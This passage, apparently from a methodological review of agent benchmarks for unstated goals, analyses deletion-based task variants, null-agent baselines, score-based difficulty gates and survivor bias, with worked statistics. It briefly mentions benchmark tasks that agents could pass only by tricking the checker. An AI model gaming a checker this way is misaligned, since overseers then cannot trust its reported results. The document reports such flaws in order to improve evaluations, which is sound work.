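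Finally, an agent attempts each variant several times, usually three. The pipeline records which of the task's checkpoints the agent passed in each trial, then sorts the variants into four classes. The table gives the number of variants in each class for TheAgentCompany, where deletion produced 233 candidates. For the MCP-Atlas variants in the released benchmark, the table gives the share that models passed at least once in three trials, before and after the removal, averaged over five models.

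| Class | What happens in the trials | TheAgentCompany variants | MCP-Atlas pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All fail | 146 (63%) | 95% → 10% |
| Divergent | At least one succeeds, but the end states differ | 54 (23%) | 97% → 65% |
| Benign | All succeed with the same end state | 15 (6%) | 97% → 94% |
| New task | All fail in the same way, but complete the shortened instruction | 18 (8%) | Excluded |

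Deletion can create a new task by changing the goal instead of hiding it. If an instruction to find all users aged 18 to 34 loses the ages, the agent will sensibly return all users, and the original checker will mark that result wrong. Pu and colleagues use a language model to identify such variants, then discard them. Anyone who makes unstated-goal tasks by deletion needs a similar check, because an agent that correctly follows the remaining text hasn't failed to infer anything.

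Pu and colleagues also let agents question a simulated user who knew the missing text. The average pass rate on MCP-Atlas then rose from 10% to 63% for outcome-critical variants and stayed at 94% for benign ones. The agents could therefore do much of the outcome-critical work once they had the information.

The benign class is the closest to what a test of goal inference needs, because the agent reliably succeeds without the missing text. It is the smallest class in TheAgentCompany, with 15 of 233 variants, and these may not require inference from the context. In one benign variant, the pipeline removed the fact that a job description was for a newly graduated software engineer. The agent may have found this in a file, read it elsewhere in the instruction, or guessed it. Running the variant again without the files would help show which.

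LHAW's results for goal segments are hard to interpret because its goal category includes the output's filename, format and required columns as well as its purpose. An agent could understand the purpose and calculate the payroll correctly, but still fail by saving the file under the wrong name. When the missing text included a goal segment, models passed 35% to 48% of MCP-Atlas variants, compared with 39% to 47% of all variants. On SWE-Bench Pro, they passed 57% to 64%, compared with 69% to 79% overall.

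### What three failed trials can prove

Three trials are too few to classify a single variant reliably. If an agent solves a variant 30% of the time, it will fail three trials in a row 34% of the time (0.7³), and the variant will look outcome-critical. A variant that it solves 70% of the time will look benign equally often. After three failures in three trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is still 63%. With nine trials, the agent would fail every trial of the 30% variant only 4% of the time.

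The published results suggest that this error was uncommon in TheAgentCompany. Pu and colleagues released 40 outcome-critical variants, and Gemini 3 Flash, whose trials produced the counts in the table, passed 7% of them at least once in three trials. Those must be new trials, since a variant is classed as outcome-critical only if every earlier trial failed. If the model could solve such variants 30% of the time, it would have passed about 66% of them at least once, so most of its earlier failures were not bad luck.

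Some of the original tasks were too hard, which is a more serious problem. For four of the 13 TheAgentCompany tasks, no reference model fully completed the task even with the whole instruction. Agents would probably fail any variant of those four, whatever text was removed, and the pipeline would label it outcome-critical. When models were given the full instructions, their pass rates were only 45% to 63% for the released outcome-critical variants, compared with 80% to 100% for the benign ones. The count of 146 therefore includes an unknown number of variants for which the missing text made no difference. MCP-Atlas mostly avoids this problem because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three reference models had each passed at least once in three attempts with the full instruction. A pass there means meeting at least 75% of the checkpoints.

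The classes also depend on which model runs the trials. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 passed none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the others, as the definitions require, so the classes were probably assigned from its trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the same outcome-critical variants at least once, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%, all without the missing text and without asking anyone.

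If any model succeeds, that is decent evidence that an agent can recover or guess the missing information. One model's failure is only weak evidence that agents can't, so it is worth running several models before rejecting a task as unrecoverable, and repeating the trials when better models appear.

### Removing every clue on purpose

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare an ambiguous goal with a missing one. They adapted 48 tasks from two benchmarks of practical computer work and wrote six variants of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They ran every original and variant three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The checker always tests for the original task.

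In one task, the full instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal gives the file's location and what the agent mustn't use or open, but not what to do. A person who received that version would have no reason to submit a line count.

Huang and colleagues' rules for a missing goal require the writer to remove leftover clues, and to compare tool names, descriptions and error messages with the full version in case one of them reveals the goal. In the line-counting task, the full instruction names a tool called "file_submit_linecount". Deleting the goal from the instruction would achieve very little if the agent could still see that name.

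Agents completed the full tasks within the rules 76.5% of the time. Success fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. The writers tried to make the missing goals unrecoverable, so the 12.5% is best read as a measure of guessing and leftover clues, not of how well agents infer goals from good evidence. A benchmark that supplies such evidence could use a figure like this as a baseline and measure how much the evidence raises it.

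In LHAW, making the text vague was more harmful than deleting it. Vague wording produced 173 outcome-critical variants of TheAgentCompany tasks and 5 benign ones, compared with 146 and 15 for deletion. Pu and colleagues suggest that phrases like "the file" lead agents to make confident assumptions, while a visible gap may prompt them to look for what is missing. In AM-Bench, however, the ambiguous versions keep a broad goal or a few candidate outcomes, so the agent has more information than it would with no goal.

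The scoring also contributes to the difference. AM-Bench doesn't reply when an agent asks a question, so a run that stops to ask usually fails. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked then did as well as it does with the full instruction, success with a missing goal would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, above the 31.6% they estimate for an ambiguous goal. Agents recognised that they needed help more often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous and could be misread.

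When constraints were missing, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, about the same as with the full instruction, but every run that completed the task broke the original rules. In at least one task, the edit reversed a constraint instead of just omitting it. The full version of this scheduling task forbids the agent to open certain profiles and validation files. The version without the constraint invites it to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the checker then fails it for doing so. Failure on that task therefore isn't evidence that agents are bad at inferring constraints.

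### Removing earlier sessions

Some tasks in *π-Bench* come in linked groups of two or three, with six groups for each of the five simulated users. The last task in each group depends on preferences or decisions from earlier sessions. In a context ablation, the researchers removed those sessions and ran only the last task of each group.

They scored proactivity and completeness separately. Proactivity is the share of hidden intents that the agent acts on, or asks a well-aimed question about, before the user has to volunteer them. Completeness is the share of the final checklist that the agent satisfies. Without the earlier sessions, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points across three models, while completeness fell by only 2.5. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell the most, from 78.5 to 64.9, and MiniMax M2.7's fell the least, from 64.8 to 59.7.

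Completeness barely changed because the simulated user eventually supplies any intent that the agent misses. An agent that learns nothing from the history can therefore still produce most of the finished work after more prompting. A benchmark maker who looked only at the final work would conclude that the earlier sessions hardly mattered. A context ablation in any task with a helpful simulated user has to measure what the agent did before the user helped.

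The 9.5-point drop is good evidence that the earlier sessions help, but agents still handled 52% to 65% of the intents without them. Many of those intents must have been recoverable in other ways, such as from general knowledge, from the remaining files or by asking. *π-Bench* gives a question the same credit as an inference, so an agent can make up for some of the lost history by asking more, and the loss in inference alone could be larger than 9.5 points.

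An average also can't identify which tasks depend on their history. The same drop could come from a small loss on every task or a large loss on a few. To validate individual tasks, a benchmark maker would need to list the intents that agents recover with the history and miss without it. The maker should also run the shortened task with those intents stated. If the agent still fails, the earlier sessions may have held something else the agent needed to do the work, such as a file.

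### Stating the implied changes

*Pixels or Code?* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces VAO-Bench, a benchmark of edits to charts, diagrams and web pages. A system receives a picture and a short instruction that states one change. The system must work out what else has to change as a result. Guo, Shi and colleagues also added this missing part of the goal back.

In one example, a dashboard shows measurements of 42, 74, 86 and 95, and an alert for each value above the threshold of 80. The instruction is to raise the threshold to 90. The measurement of 86 should then change from a warning to normal, and the alert count should fall from two to one. The benchmark scores the requested edit and these derived changes separately.

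On a subset of 316 tasks, Guo and colleagues compared the ordinary instruction with a detailed one that spelled out every change. With the detailed instruction, the derived-change score of GPT-Image-2, which edits the picture directly, rose from 0.55 to 0.87. The score of DeepSeek-Flash, which writes code to redraw the picture, rose from 0.65 to 0.89. When DeepSeek-Flash received the original source code instead of the detailed instruction, its score rose only to 0.70, so difficulty in reading or reproducing the picture wasn't the main cause of its errors.

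If a system succeeds only when it has worked out the change and then carries it out, and if knowing the change makes execution equally likely in both conditions, then

P(infer) ≈ score with the change unstated / score with the change stated

For GPT-Image-2 this gives 0.551 / 0.868, so on this estimate it inferred about 63% of the implied changes. The score of 0.868 was with every change spelled out, so it failed to carry out about 13% of them even then.

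The requested edits provide a check on this method. The ordinary instruction already states them, so spelling out the other changes shouldn't help much, and the ratio should be close to 1. But GPT-Image-2's score on requested edits rose from 0.733 to 0.916, a ratio of 0.80. The longer instructions must have helped in other ways, perhaps by describing the edit more precisely. Dividing GPT-Image-2's original estimate of 0.63 by 0.80 gives a rough corrected estimate of 0.79. The same calculation for DeepSeek-Flash raises its estimate from 0.74 to 0.85.

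Guo and colleagues conclude that inferring implied changes is the central bottleneck. The results support the view that such inference is difficult, but the rise in the requested-edit scores suggests that the raw gain overstates the difficulty. A goal added back to an agent task should be as brief as an ordinary user would make it. In the expense task, adding "submit the Lisbon claim" tests whether the agent lacked the goal. Listing which receipts to attach and which buttons to press would also give the agent part of the solution.

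### Agents that understand nothing

The simplest such test for a game is random play. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation first runs each game with random actions for up to 50,000 steps and checks that they complete no level. It then extends the run to a million steps, during which random actions may complete only the first level.

The Foundation also builds a map of each level, in which every distinct state of the game is a point and every possible action is an arrow to another point. It uses the map to calculate the probability that random play wins, or to put bounds on that probability when the level is too large to map completely. The Foundation's limit is one win in 10,000 attempts. The first level of the game ls20 has a probability of exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit, but the Foundation allows some lucky wins on opening levels.

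Even if random play rarely wins, another strategy may work without understanding the task. A program that clicks each object in turn may do much better than one that clicks at random. The scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* limits what such a program can gain. Official runs stop when an agent has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, and an agent that finishes the level right at that limit scores only 4% for it.

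An agent that does nothing can score well on office tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns empty responses on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In 38% of those tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the checker passes any agent that leaves the booking records unchanged. Only 6% of the shop tasks have this flaw.

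The baseline changes the meaning of every other score. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks may have passed all the impossible ones, which make up 38% of the set, by leaving the records alone. It would then have solved only 19% of the remaining tasks. Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, where the language model grading answers accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

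Several benchmarks for unstated goals include situations in which the agent should stay silent. An agent that always stays silent would pass all of these, so a benchmark maker should report that agent's score alongside the models' scores, or score these situations separately from those that call for action. In PIRA-Bench, an always-silent agent scores zero overall, because it finds none of the intents in the sequences that contain them.

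An agent with one fixed habit is a harder baseline to beat. In the sound version of the expense task, a program that completes and submits any open draft would pass without reading the finance notice or the claim history. A real model with the same habit might pass 90% of the time with the clues removed, which would make the context seem unnecessary even though a careful person would use it.

The remedy is to write a second task with the same message and half-finished form but evidence for a different goal. For example, a bank record and a note from finance could show that the company has already paid for the Lisbon trip, so the right action is to delete the draft. An agent that always submits the form passes only one of the two tasks, while an agent that reads the evidence can pass both. The proactive tasks in KnowU-Bench similarly repeat each situation for users with different habits.

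## Selecting tasks by how models score

Benchmark makers also run capable models on candidate tasks and use the scores to decide which to keep. A difficulty gate is a rule that keeps a task only if chosen models pass or fail it in a set pattern. Most gates discard tasks that every model passes. For example, *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about large collections of workplace documents, gave each question to three models and dropped those that all three answered correctly. When the goal is unstated, makers may hope that such a gate also removes signposted tasks, because any competent model can follow an order in an email.

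Some gates also discard tasks that models fail completely. *SGR-Bench* (2026), a test of search agents, leaves out tasks on which a baseline model makes no meaningful progress, because these "often reflect ill-posed task specifications". A goal that no model can find may be impossible for anyone to infer from the task.

### What a unanimous result can't prove

A task that every model passes may make its goal too obvious, or it may be a sound task that the models are good at. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games when its reasoning was preserved. A filter that rejected tasks based only on results from that setup would discard nearly all of the games.

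In AGORA, two models outside the three-model selection panel solved 92% to 95% of the discarded questions, but only 59% and 50% of the kept ones. The discarded questions were therefore easy in general, not just for the panel. These scores don't show why they were easy, so someone still has to read a discarded task to find out whether one cue gave it away.

When every model fails a task, the result is just as hard to interpret. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had honestly passed. In 14 of them, the task author's own solution failed. In another 8, most failures came from the computing infrastructure, and 4 more could be passed only by tricking the checker. At least 26 of the tasks (21%) had an identifiable fault. Another 78 passed every check for faults, and there was too little evidence to judge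 the remaining 21.

Each of those 78 tasks had a working reference solution. When a task doesn't state its goal, such a solution shows that an agent can reach the goal, but not that anyone can infer it.

Newer models sometimes solve tasks that all earlier models failed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 completed five public ARC-AGI-3 games that no model had beaten before. People had already finished all five, but a filter that required at least one model to pass would have rejected them in June.

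### How *Implicit Intelligence* builds its scenarios

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter use model results first to write their phone scenarios and then to select them. A planner model drafts a scenario from a type of hidden requirement and a description of an invented user, and a second model attempts it. If the attempt succeeds, the planner reads the record of the run and makes the scenario harder, for instance by adding a time constraint, a required order of steps, or something the agent must verify. This repeats until the second model fails or the planner reaches the limit on rounds.

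Stopping at the first failure doesn't show that the last rewrite made the scenario harder. A model that passes a scenario 80% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five rounds (1 − 0.8⁵), even if the rewrites change nothing. Running the final version and the one before it several times each would show whether the last rewrite mattered.

A rewrite can also make a scenario harder without making its goal harder to infer. In one published scenario from the accessibility category, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast through one earbud. To pass, the agent must connect the AirPods, turn on mono audio so that both people hear everything, centre the left-right balance, and leave the podcast playing. The need for mono audio is a good hidden requirement, but turning it on pauses the podcast, so an agent that understood the need would still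 fail if it didn't press play again.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns of a similar problem when task writers start from a prompt that works and remove words until the model fails. The resulting task may be "trivial once well specified". The planner in *Implicit Intelligence* adds complications instead of deleting words, but it also searches for failures regardless of their cause.

After human review, the difficulty gate keeps a scenario only if at least one frontier model scores 70% or less and at least one scores 100%. The models named for this step are GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

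If the score is the share of criteria that a model meets, the 70% limit can make a scenario's selection depend on how many routine criteria its author wrote. The AirPods scenario has four criteria, so a model that misses only mono audio scores 75%. The published results would count that as a failure, since a pass requires all the criteria, but the score is above the limit. If some models missed only mono audio and the rest passed everything, the gate would discard the scenario, even though it separated the models by exactly the ability of interest. In a scenario with three criteria, a single miss gives 67%, which is below the limit.

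Of the 205 scenarios in the final set, 70 test unstated goals. The others test whether agents avoid irreversible damage (56), protect privacy (46) and adapt to a user's accessibility needs (33). When the paper came out in February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of all scenarios and 51.4% of the 70 with unstated goals. On Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's latest leaderboard, dated 10 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2%. The newest models listed are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well today's best models do.

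### The arithmetic of a gate

A simplified gate shows how much such a rule can affect the scores. Suppose that four models each attempt a task once, that each passes with probability *p*, and that their results are independent. The gate keeps the task unless all four pass or all four fail:

P(keep) = 1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴

This is 0.88 when *p* is 0.5, 0.34 when *p* is 0.9, and 0.11 when *p* is 0.97. The table shows the gate applied to an invented pool of 1,000 candidate tasks, most of them easy for the models.

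| Chance that a model passes | Candidate tasks | Chance of keeping each | Tasks kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600 | 11% | 69 |
| 90% | 200 | 34% | 69 |
| 50% | 100 | 88% | 88 |
| 10% | 100 | 34% | 34 |

The selection rule raises the share of tasks that models pass half the time from 10% of the candidates to 34% of the kept tasks, and lowers the share of the easiest tasks from 60% to 27%. The models' average score falls from 82% on the candidates to 59% on the kept tasks. Both averages come from the same runs, so the drop is due entirely to the selection rule.

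The rule also keeps the four models' average score in the selection runs between 25% and 75%, however good the models are, because each kept task has at least one pass and one failure among them. With five models, the limits are 20% and 80%. The five models named in the *Implicit Intelligence* gate average 37% in the published results.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter contrast models' low scores on their tasks with near-perfect scores on established reasoning benchmarks, and suggest that inferring unstated needs is a separate ability. It may well be, but the contrast is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a score-based gate like theirs would have prevented near-perfect scores in any subject.

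Real models differ in ability, and their results are correlated. If they tend to fail the same tasks, more results are unanimous and the gate keeps fewer tasks. Adding a weak model has the opposite effect, because the gate then keeps tasks that the weak model fails and all the strong models pass.

Ambiguous tasks pass the gate easily. In the version of the expense task with two open drafts, a model that can't determine which claim the user means picks Lisbon about half the time, so the gate keeps the task 88% of the time. Suppose human reviewers approve 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are ambiguous like this one and 950 are sound tasks that models pass 90% of the time. The gate keeps about 44 of the ambiguous tasks and 327 of the sound ones, so the ambiguous share rises from 5% to 12%.

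Two studies suggest this happens in practice. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed the questions that a chosen model found easy from four language datasets. Human annotators had disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected simple questions that at least one model had failed and grouped similar ones into families. People could solve the main question in 251 families, but an audit then removed 115 of these families for problems such as ambiguity, wrong answers and variants that had changed the question.

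Kelly and colleagues audited their questions after selecting for failure, whereas *Implicit Intelligence* puts human review before the final gate. Reviewing first avoids running models on bad tasks, but any bad tasks the reviewers miss then make up a larger share of those the gate keeps. A second human review of the kept tasks would be worthwhile, starting with those that strong models failed.

### Tasks that were hard only once

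Some of the fall from 82% to 59% in the example is due to luck. When a task that each model passes 97% of the time gets through the gate, it is usually because one of the four models had a rare failure. The models' average score on such a task is about 74% in the selection runs, but it returns to 97% if they try again. Very hard tasks look easier than they are, as they do under the two-person rule for games. Tasks that models pass 10% of the time average 29% in the selection runs.

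If all four models attempted the kept tasks again, their average would rise from 59% to 68%. That 9-point rise is the effect of luck in the selection runs. The remaining gap between 68% and 82% exists because the gate kept harder tasks. A benchmark maker can measure the effect of luck by running the same models again, and should publish only the new scores.

More attempts let in more of these easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate question if any of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so each question got 20 attempts. A question that every model passes 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of being kept. This suits their purpose of studying occasional failures on simple questions. The five best models in their results, all released after the questions were collected, answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

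### Models judged on their own failures

A model whose results are used to select the tasks can be at a disadvantage against one whose results aren't. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied rules that keep a question only if few enough of the models on a panel solve it. Sometimes the other models' results leave a question right at the limit, so one model's result decides whether it is kept. The question then counts against that model if it fails, but is dropped without giving it any credit if it succeeds. When the same answers are used for both selection and the final score, a model's effect on selection can therefore never raise its own score.

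Li measured the size of this penalty by drawing random panels from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a member of an eight-model panel scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had voted in its place. In a panel of 96, each model had much less influence, and the loss was 0.39 points. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

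Li also scored the panel members on the same programming tasks in a different prompt format, to see how much of the penalty would carry over to answers that hadn't been used to select the tasks. About a third of it remained. Although this wasn't a rerun of the same prompts, it suggests that most of the penalty came from failures specific to one set of answers, and the rest from weaknesses in the models that the selection had exposed.

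The penalty can extend to related models. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, models in that line that hadn't voted scored 0.66 points lower than comparable models outside it. Phang and colleagues had earlier found a much stronger effect with a harsher filter. The penalty was largest for models built from the same base as the one used for filtering. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

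Li's result doesn't carry over directly to *Implicit Intelligence*, whose gate also requires a success. A model's score falls when its failure keeps in a scenario that every other model passes, and rises when its success keeps in one that every other model fails. Which effect is larger depends on the candidate pool. In the invented example, most candidates are easy, so the first effect is larger and panel members score 9 points lower in the selection runs than an equally able outsider. The balance could be different after a planner has spent several rounds making scenarios harder.

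The maker can use held-out models, which take no part in the selection, to check whether selection puts the panel at a disadvantage. The maker scores both groups on all the candidates and again on the kept tasks, using fresh runs for the panel. If panel members drop further than held-out models of similar ability, the gate has favored tasks that panel members are especially bad at. Li made a similar comparison for MMLU-Pro, which used eight models to filter questions from MMLU. Five of those models dropped 1.68 points further on the kept questions than similar models that hadn't taken part. Human reviewers had also removed questions, so filtering by models may not explain the whole difference.

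The *Implicit Intelligence* leaderboard includes several models that the paper doesn't name as gate models. At their default settings, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 52.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 42.4% and GPT-5.4 scores 27.3%. The scenarios are evidently difficult for these models too, so chance failures by the gate models during selection don't fully explain the low scores. But without scores on the discarded scenarios, a reader can't determine whether the selection puts the gate models at a disadvantage.

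### Rankings, but not failure rates

Gating makes sense if a benchmark is meant to rank models, because tasks that all models pass or all models fail don't help to tell them apart. Suppose one model on the panel passes 840 of 1,000 candidate tasks and another passes 800. All the models pass 670 of the tasks and all fail 70. Discarding those 740 leaves the two models with 170 and 130 passes out of 260, or 65% and 50%. Their order stays the same, the gap grows from 4 points to 15, and each new model has to run only about a quarter of the tasks.

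In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested a related rule on agents that had played no part in selecting the tasks. The rule keeps tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven agent benchmarks and still ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full set (the average rank correlation was about 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). Keeping only the hardest tasks worked badly, with a correlation of 0.64 across the tests. Scores were much harder to recover than rankings, so Ndzomga advises benchmark operators to report rankings from the reduced set, not raw scores.

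These results support using a gated set to rank models, provided that its makers name the models on the panel and take care when comparing them with other models. In AGORA, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 59.4% and GPT-5.5 scores 54.7%, but only GPT-5.5 was on the panel. The gap is small enough that task selection or ordinary sampling error could explain it.

Scores from small task sets need extra caution. On the unstated-goal scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 Pro has 36 passes out of 70 (51.4%) and Claude Opus 4.6 has 35 (50.0%). The two are effectively tied on these scenarios, although Claude leads overall.

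Scores on a gated set don't measure how often agents miss unstated goals in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 Pro's 48.3% doesn't mean it misunderstands half of what its users leave unsaid, because the planner rewrote scenarios to make models fail and the gate then removed those that every model passed. Kelly and colleagues say their questions are not "a uniform sample of everyday queries", and these scenarios aren't either. Publishing the models' scores on all the reviewed candidates would show how much the final gate lowered the results, but not how often such situations arise on people's phones.

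## How discarding tasks changes the final set

Every filter discards some tasks, and a finished benchmark's scores usually cover only the rest. Survivor bias is the error of judging all tasks, or all of an agent's abilities, from the remaining tasks alone.

Discarding tasks is acceptable if the benchmark maker concludes only that agent A beats agent B on tasks whose goal most people can name. It becomes a problem if the maker also concludes that A is better at working out what people want, because people often want things they haven't made clear.

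### One batch through the filters

A hypothetical batch of 100 candidate tasks illustrates which tasks each stage discards. The batch contains 25 signposted, 45 recoverable and 30 ambiguous tasks. For 30 of the recoverable tasks, 90% of people can name the goal. For the other 15, only 70% can, because the evidence is deep in a long thread or means little to outsiders.

Experts who know each task's official goal review the batch first. Both readings of an ambiguous task make sense, so the experts can miss the ambiguity. Suppose they notice it in only 10 of the 30 ambiguous tasks. Ten new raters then name the goal of each task, and a task stays if at least eight of them name the official one. Finally, a reviewer looks for orders hidden in the context and removes the tasks that contain them.

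| | Signposted | Recoverable by 90% | Recoverable by 70% | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 25 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| After expert review | 25 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| After raters name the goal | 25 | 28 | 6 | 1 |
| After the check for orders | 0 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The filters handled the signposted and ambiguous tasks as the maker wanted. They also removed 9 of the 15 harder recoverable tasks but only 2 of the 30 easier ones, so the harder tasks fell from a third of the recoverable set to less than a fifth.

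Some of these losses are due to chance. Even if 80% of people can name a task's goal, there is a 32% chance that fewer than eight of ten raters will. A two-in-ten rule like the one for the ARC-AGI-3 games would avoid most of these losses but let the ambiguous tasks through. If the maker also skipped the check for orders, 25 of the 60 remaining tasks would be signposted, compared with 25 of the original 100.

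### Discarded questions in MS MARCO

The closest direct study of survivor bias in a benchmark comes from search. MS MARCO is a large set of search queries that researchers use to train and test ranking programs. For each query, an annotator saw about ten passages retrieved by one search system, wrote an answer, and marked the passages that supported it. The ranking dataset excludes queries for which the annotator found no answer. This removed 38% of the training queries and 45% of the development queries, which researchers use for testing.

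In *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, Gupta and MacAvaney (2022) read 150 of the discarded queries and found that only four were ill-formed. For another 20, the annotator had overlooked a passage that fully answered the question. They then ran 50 queries with neither problem through four other ranking programs, using the same collection. The most successful program returned an answer in its top ten results for 34 of the 50, and the four together returned answers for 35. If about two thirds of all the discarded queries were answerable, the development set lost roughly 30% of its original queries even though they were good questions.

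Discarding the queries for which annotators found no answer removed 47% of those that asked for a number or a description, but only 28% of those that asked for a location. Location questions are therefore overrepresented in the final dataset.

Restoring the lost queries would have required a lot of new annotation, so Gupta and MacAvaney estimated how losing them affected scores by making the filter stricter. Keeping only queries that the annotator could answer from the first passage reduced the set from 55,542 queries to 8,192. The strongest program's score fell from 0.365 to 0.332, on a scale where 1 means that a correct passage always comes first. The other three programs also scored lower, and the order of the four didn't change. This is decent evidence that discarding queries distorts absolute scores, but weak evidence that it leaves rankings unchanged, because the four programs' scores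 were far apart to begin with.

The same mechanism affects agent tasks. A rater who gives up before opening the right folder can't name a goal that depends on what is in it, and the benchmark maker may then drop a good task. The MS MARCO percentages don't apply to agent tasks, because they depend on one search system and on how many passages each annotator saw.

In MS MARCO, reading more passages could only turn an unanswerable query into an answerable one, but more thorough rating of agent tasks would rescue some discarded tasks and also disqualify some accepted ones. In the expense task, for example, a rater may open the next tab and discover the Oslo claim. Raters can also agree more easily on whether a passage answers a question than on whether a set of emails and receipts favours one goal.

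### Audits of discarded agent tasks

Nobody seems to have published a similar study of agent tasks with unstated goals, in which new people attempt the discarded tasks to see how many were sound. In the nearest equivalent, which covers ordinary command-line tasks, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues sorted 555 rejected submissions to Terminal-Bench 3 by the main reason for rejection. The most common reason was that the task was too easy, but reviewers also rejected tasks for ambiguity, unreliable environments and faulty checkers.

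On average, agents passed tasks rejected as ambiguous or underspecified 17% of the time, compared with 64% for tasks rejected as too easy. Removing the ambiguous tasks raises agents' average score unless the accepted tasks are even harder. But the ambiguous tasks couldn't have been told apart by pass rate from those with broken or unpredictable environments, which agents passed 18% of the time on average.

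This audit records why reviewers rejected each task but doesn't test whether they were right. A task labelled "ambiguous" might have been clear to someone who knew the software. A language model read each review thread once and assigned each task one reason, although a task can have several faults.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) suggests that many discards are justified. A difficulty filter cut 6,627 agent tasks from existing benchmarks to the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their trials. An automated audit reduced these to 307, and human reviewers and a senior panel selected the final 100. The human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. For instance, in all four tasks from one benchmark, the checker waited for events that never happened, so every attempt timed out.

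The questions discarded from MS MARCO were mostly good, while Harbor-Index discarded many bad tasks. A benchmark maker can't tell from the number of discards alone whether the discarded tasks were mostly good or bad.

### Goals that only some people recognise

Discarding tasks is likely to remove some whose goal is obvious mainly to a particular profession or group. Suppose that all finance clerks can see that a half-completed claim needs submitting before Friday, but only 30% of other people can. If a task needs eight correct answers from ten people to be kept, a panel of ten clerks would always keep this one, while a panel of three clerks and seven others would have about a 3% chance of keeping it.

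The evidence for this loss is mostly argument and testimony. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that high agreement "requires eliminating divergent annotators or labels". Zhao and colleagues interviewed dataset curators, one of whom described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it wasn't "perfect English". An agent benchmark could similarly lose tasks if raters misread messages in dialects they don't know.

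The review overstates its case, because a benchmark maker can also raise agreement by repairing tasks, as happened in the early rounds of AgentAbstain. But repair can cause a similar loss. If the maker adds a sentence explaining the finance deadline, the task no longer tests whether an agent already knows what a clerk would know about it.

Nobody appears to have measured how many agent tasks are discarded for this reason. The maker could easily do so by recording each rater's occupation and, before applying the threshold, comparing how often clerks and non-clerks name the official goal.

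### Goals that take a long time to find

Tasks whose evidence is sparse or slow to gather are also likely to be discarded, because raters have limited time. Suppose a goal depends on three files out of 200, and a rater picks files to read at random. A rater who reads 50 files has about a 1.5% chance of finding all three, and one who reads 150 has about a 42% chance. People search more cleverly than this, but their time limit still affects which tasks look recoverable.

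The best measurement of this kind of loss comes from MS MARCO, where annotators dropped answerable queries after seeing only about ten passages. The loss has not yet been measured for agent tasks, but some filters probably cause it. *Counsel* (2026), which presents a dataset for testing automatic judges of agents, found that some of its data-analysis tasks were underspecified. It ran two models on all tasks of the affected types and dropped any that the models failed more than half the time. The paper acknowledges that this "biases tasks to an easier subset" but accepts the bias because it is studying the judges. The same filter would be a poor choice for a test of goal inference, because it might also drop tasks whose goal is clear but too deeply buried for either model to find.

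Studies of other language tasks have linked annotator agreement to difficulty. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) grouped examples of possibly offensive language by how much annotators agreed, and found that a classifier did much worse on the examples with low agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), automatic scores matched human ratings more closely when the human raters agreed with one another. If goal inference works the same way, keeping only tasks with high agreement will raise agents' scores.

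Some of this effect comes from the labels. When people split three to two, the majority label is less reliable, so even a sensible classifier will often be marked wrong. These studies therefore don't show that all low-agreement items require more skill.

Some evidence also suggests that a filter can remove items people disagree on without removing everything they find hard. Chang and colleagues had language models filter the pairs of conversations in PADMÉ, then compared the human ratings of the kept and removed pairs. The models tended to remove pairs that people disagreed on, but not pairs that people felt less confident about. One filter removed only 36 pairs and the other only 10, so the comparison could have missed a small difference in confidence.

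### Tasks where the agent should ask or do nothing

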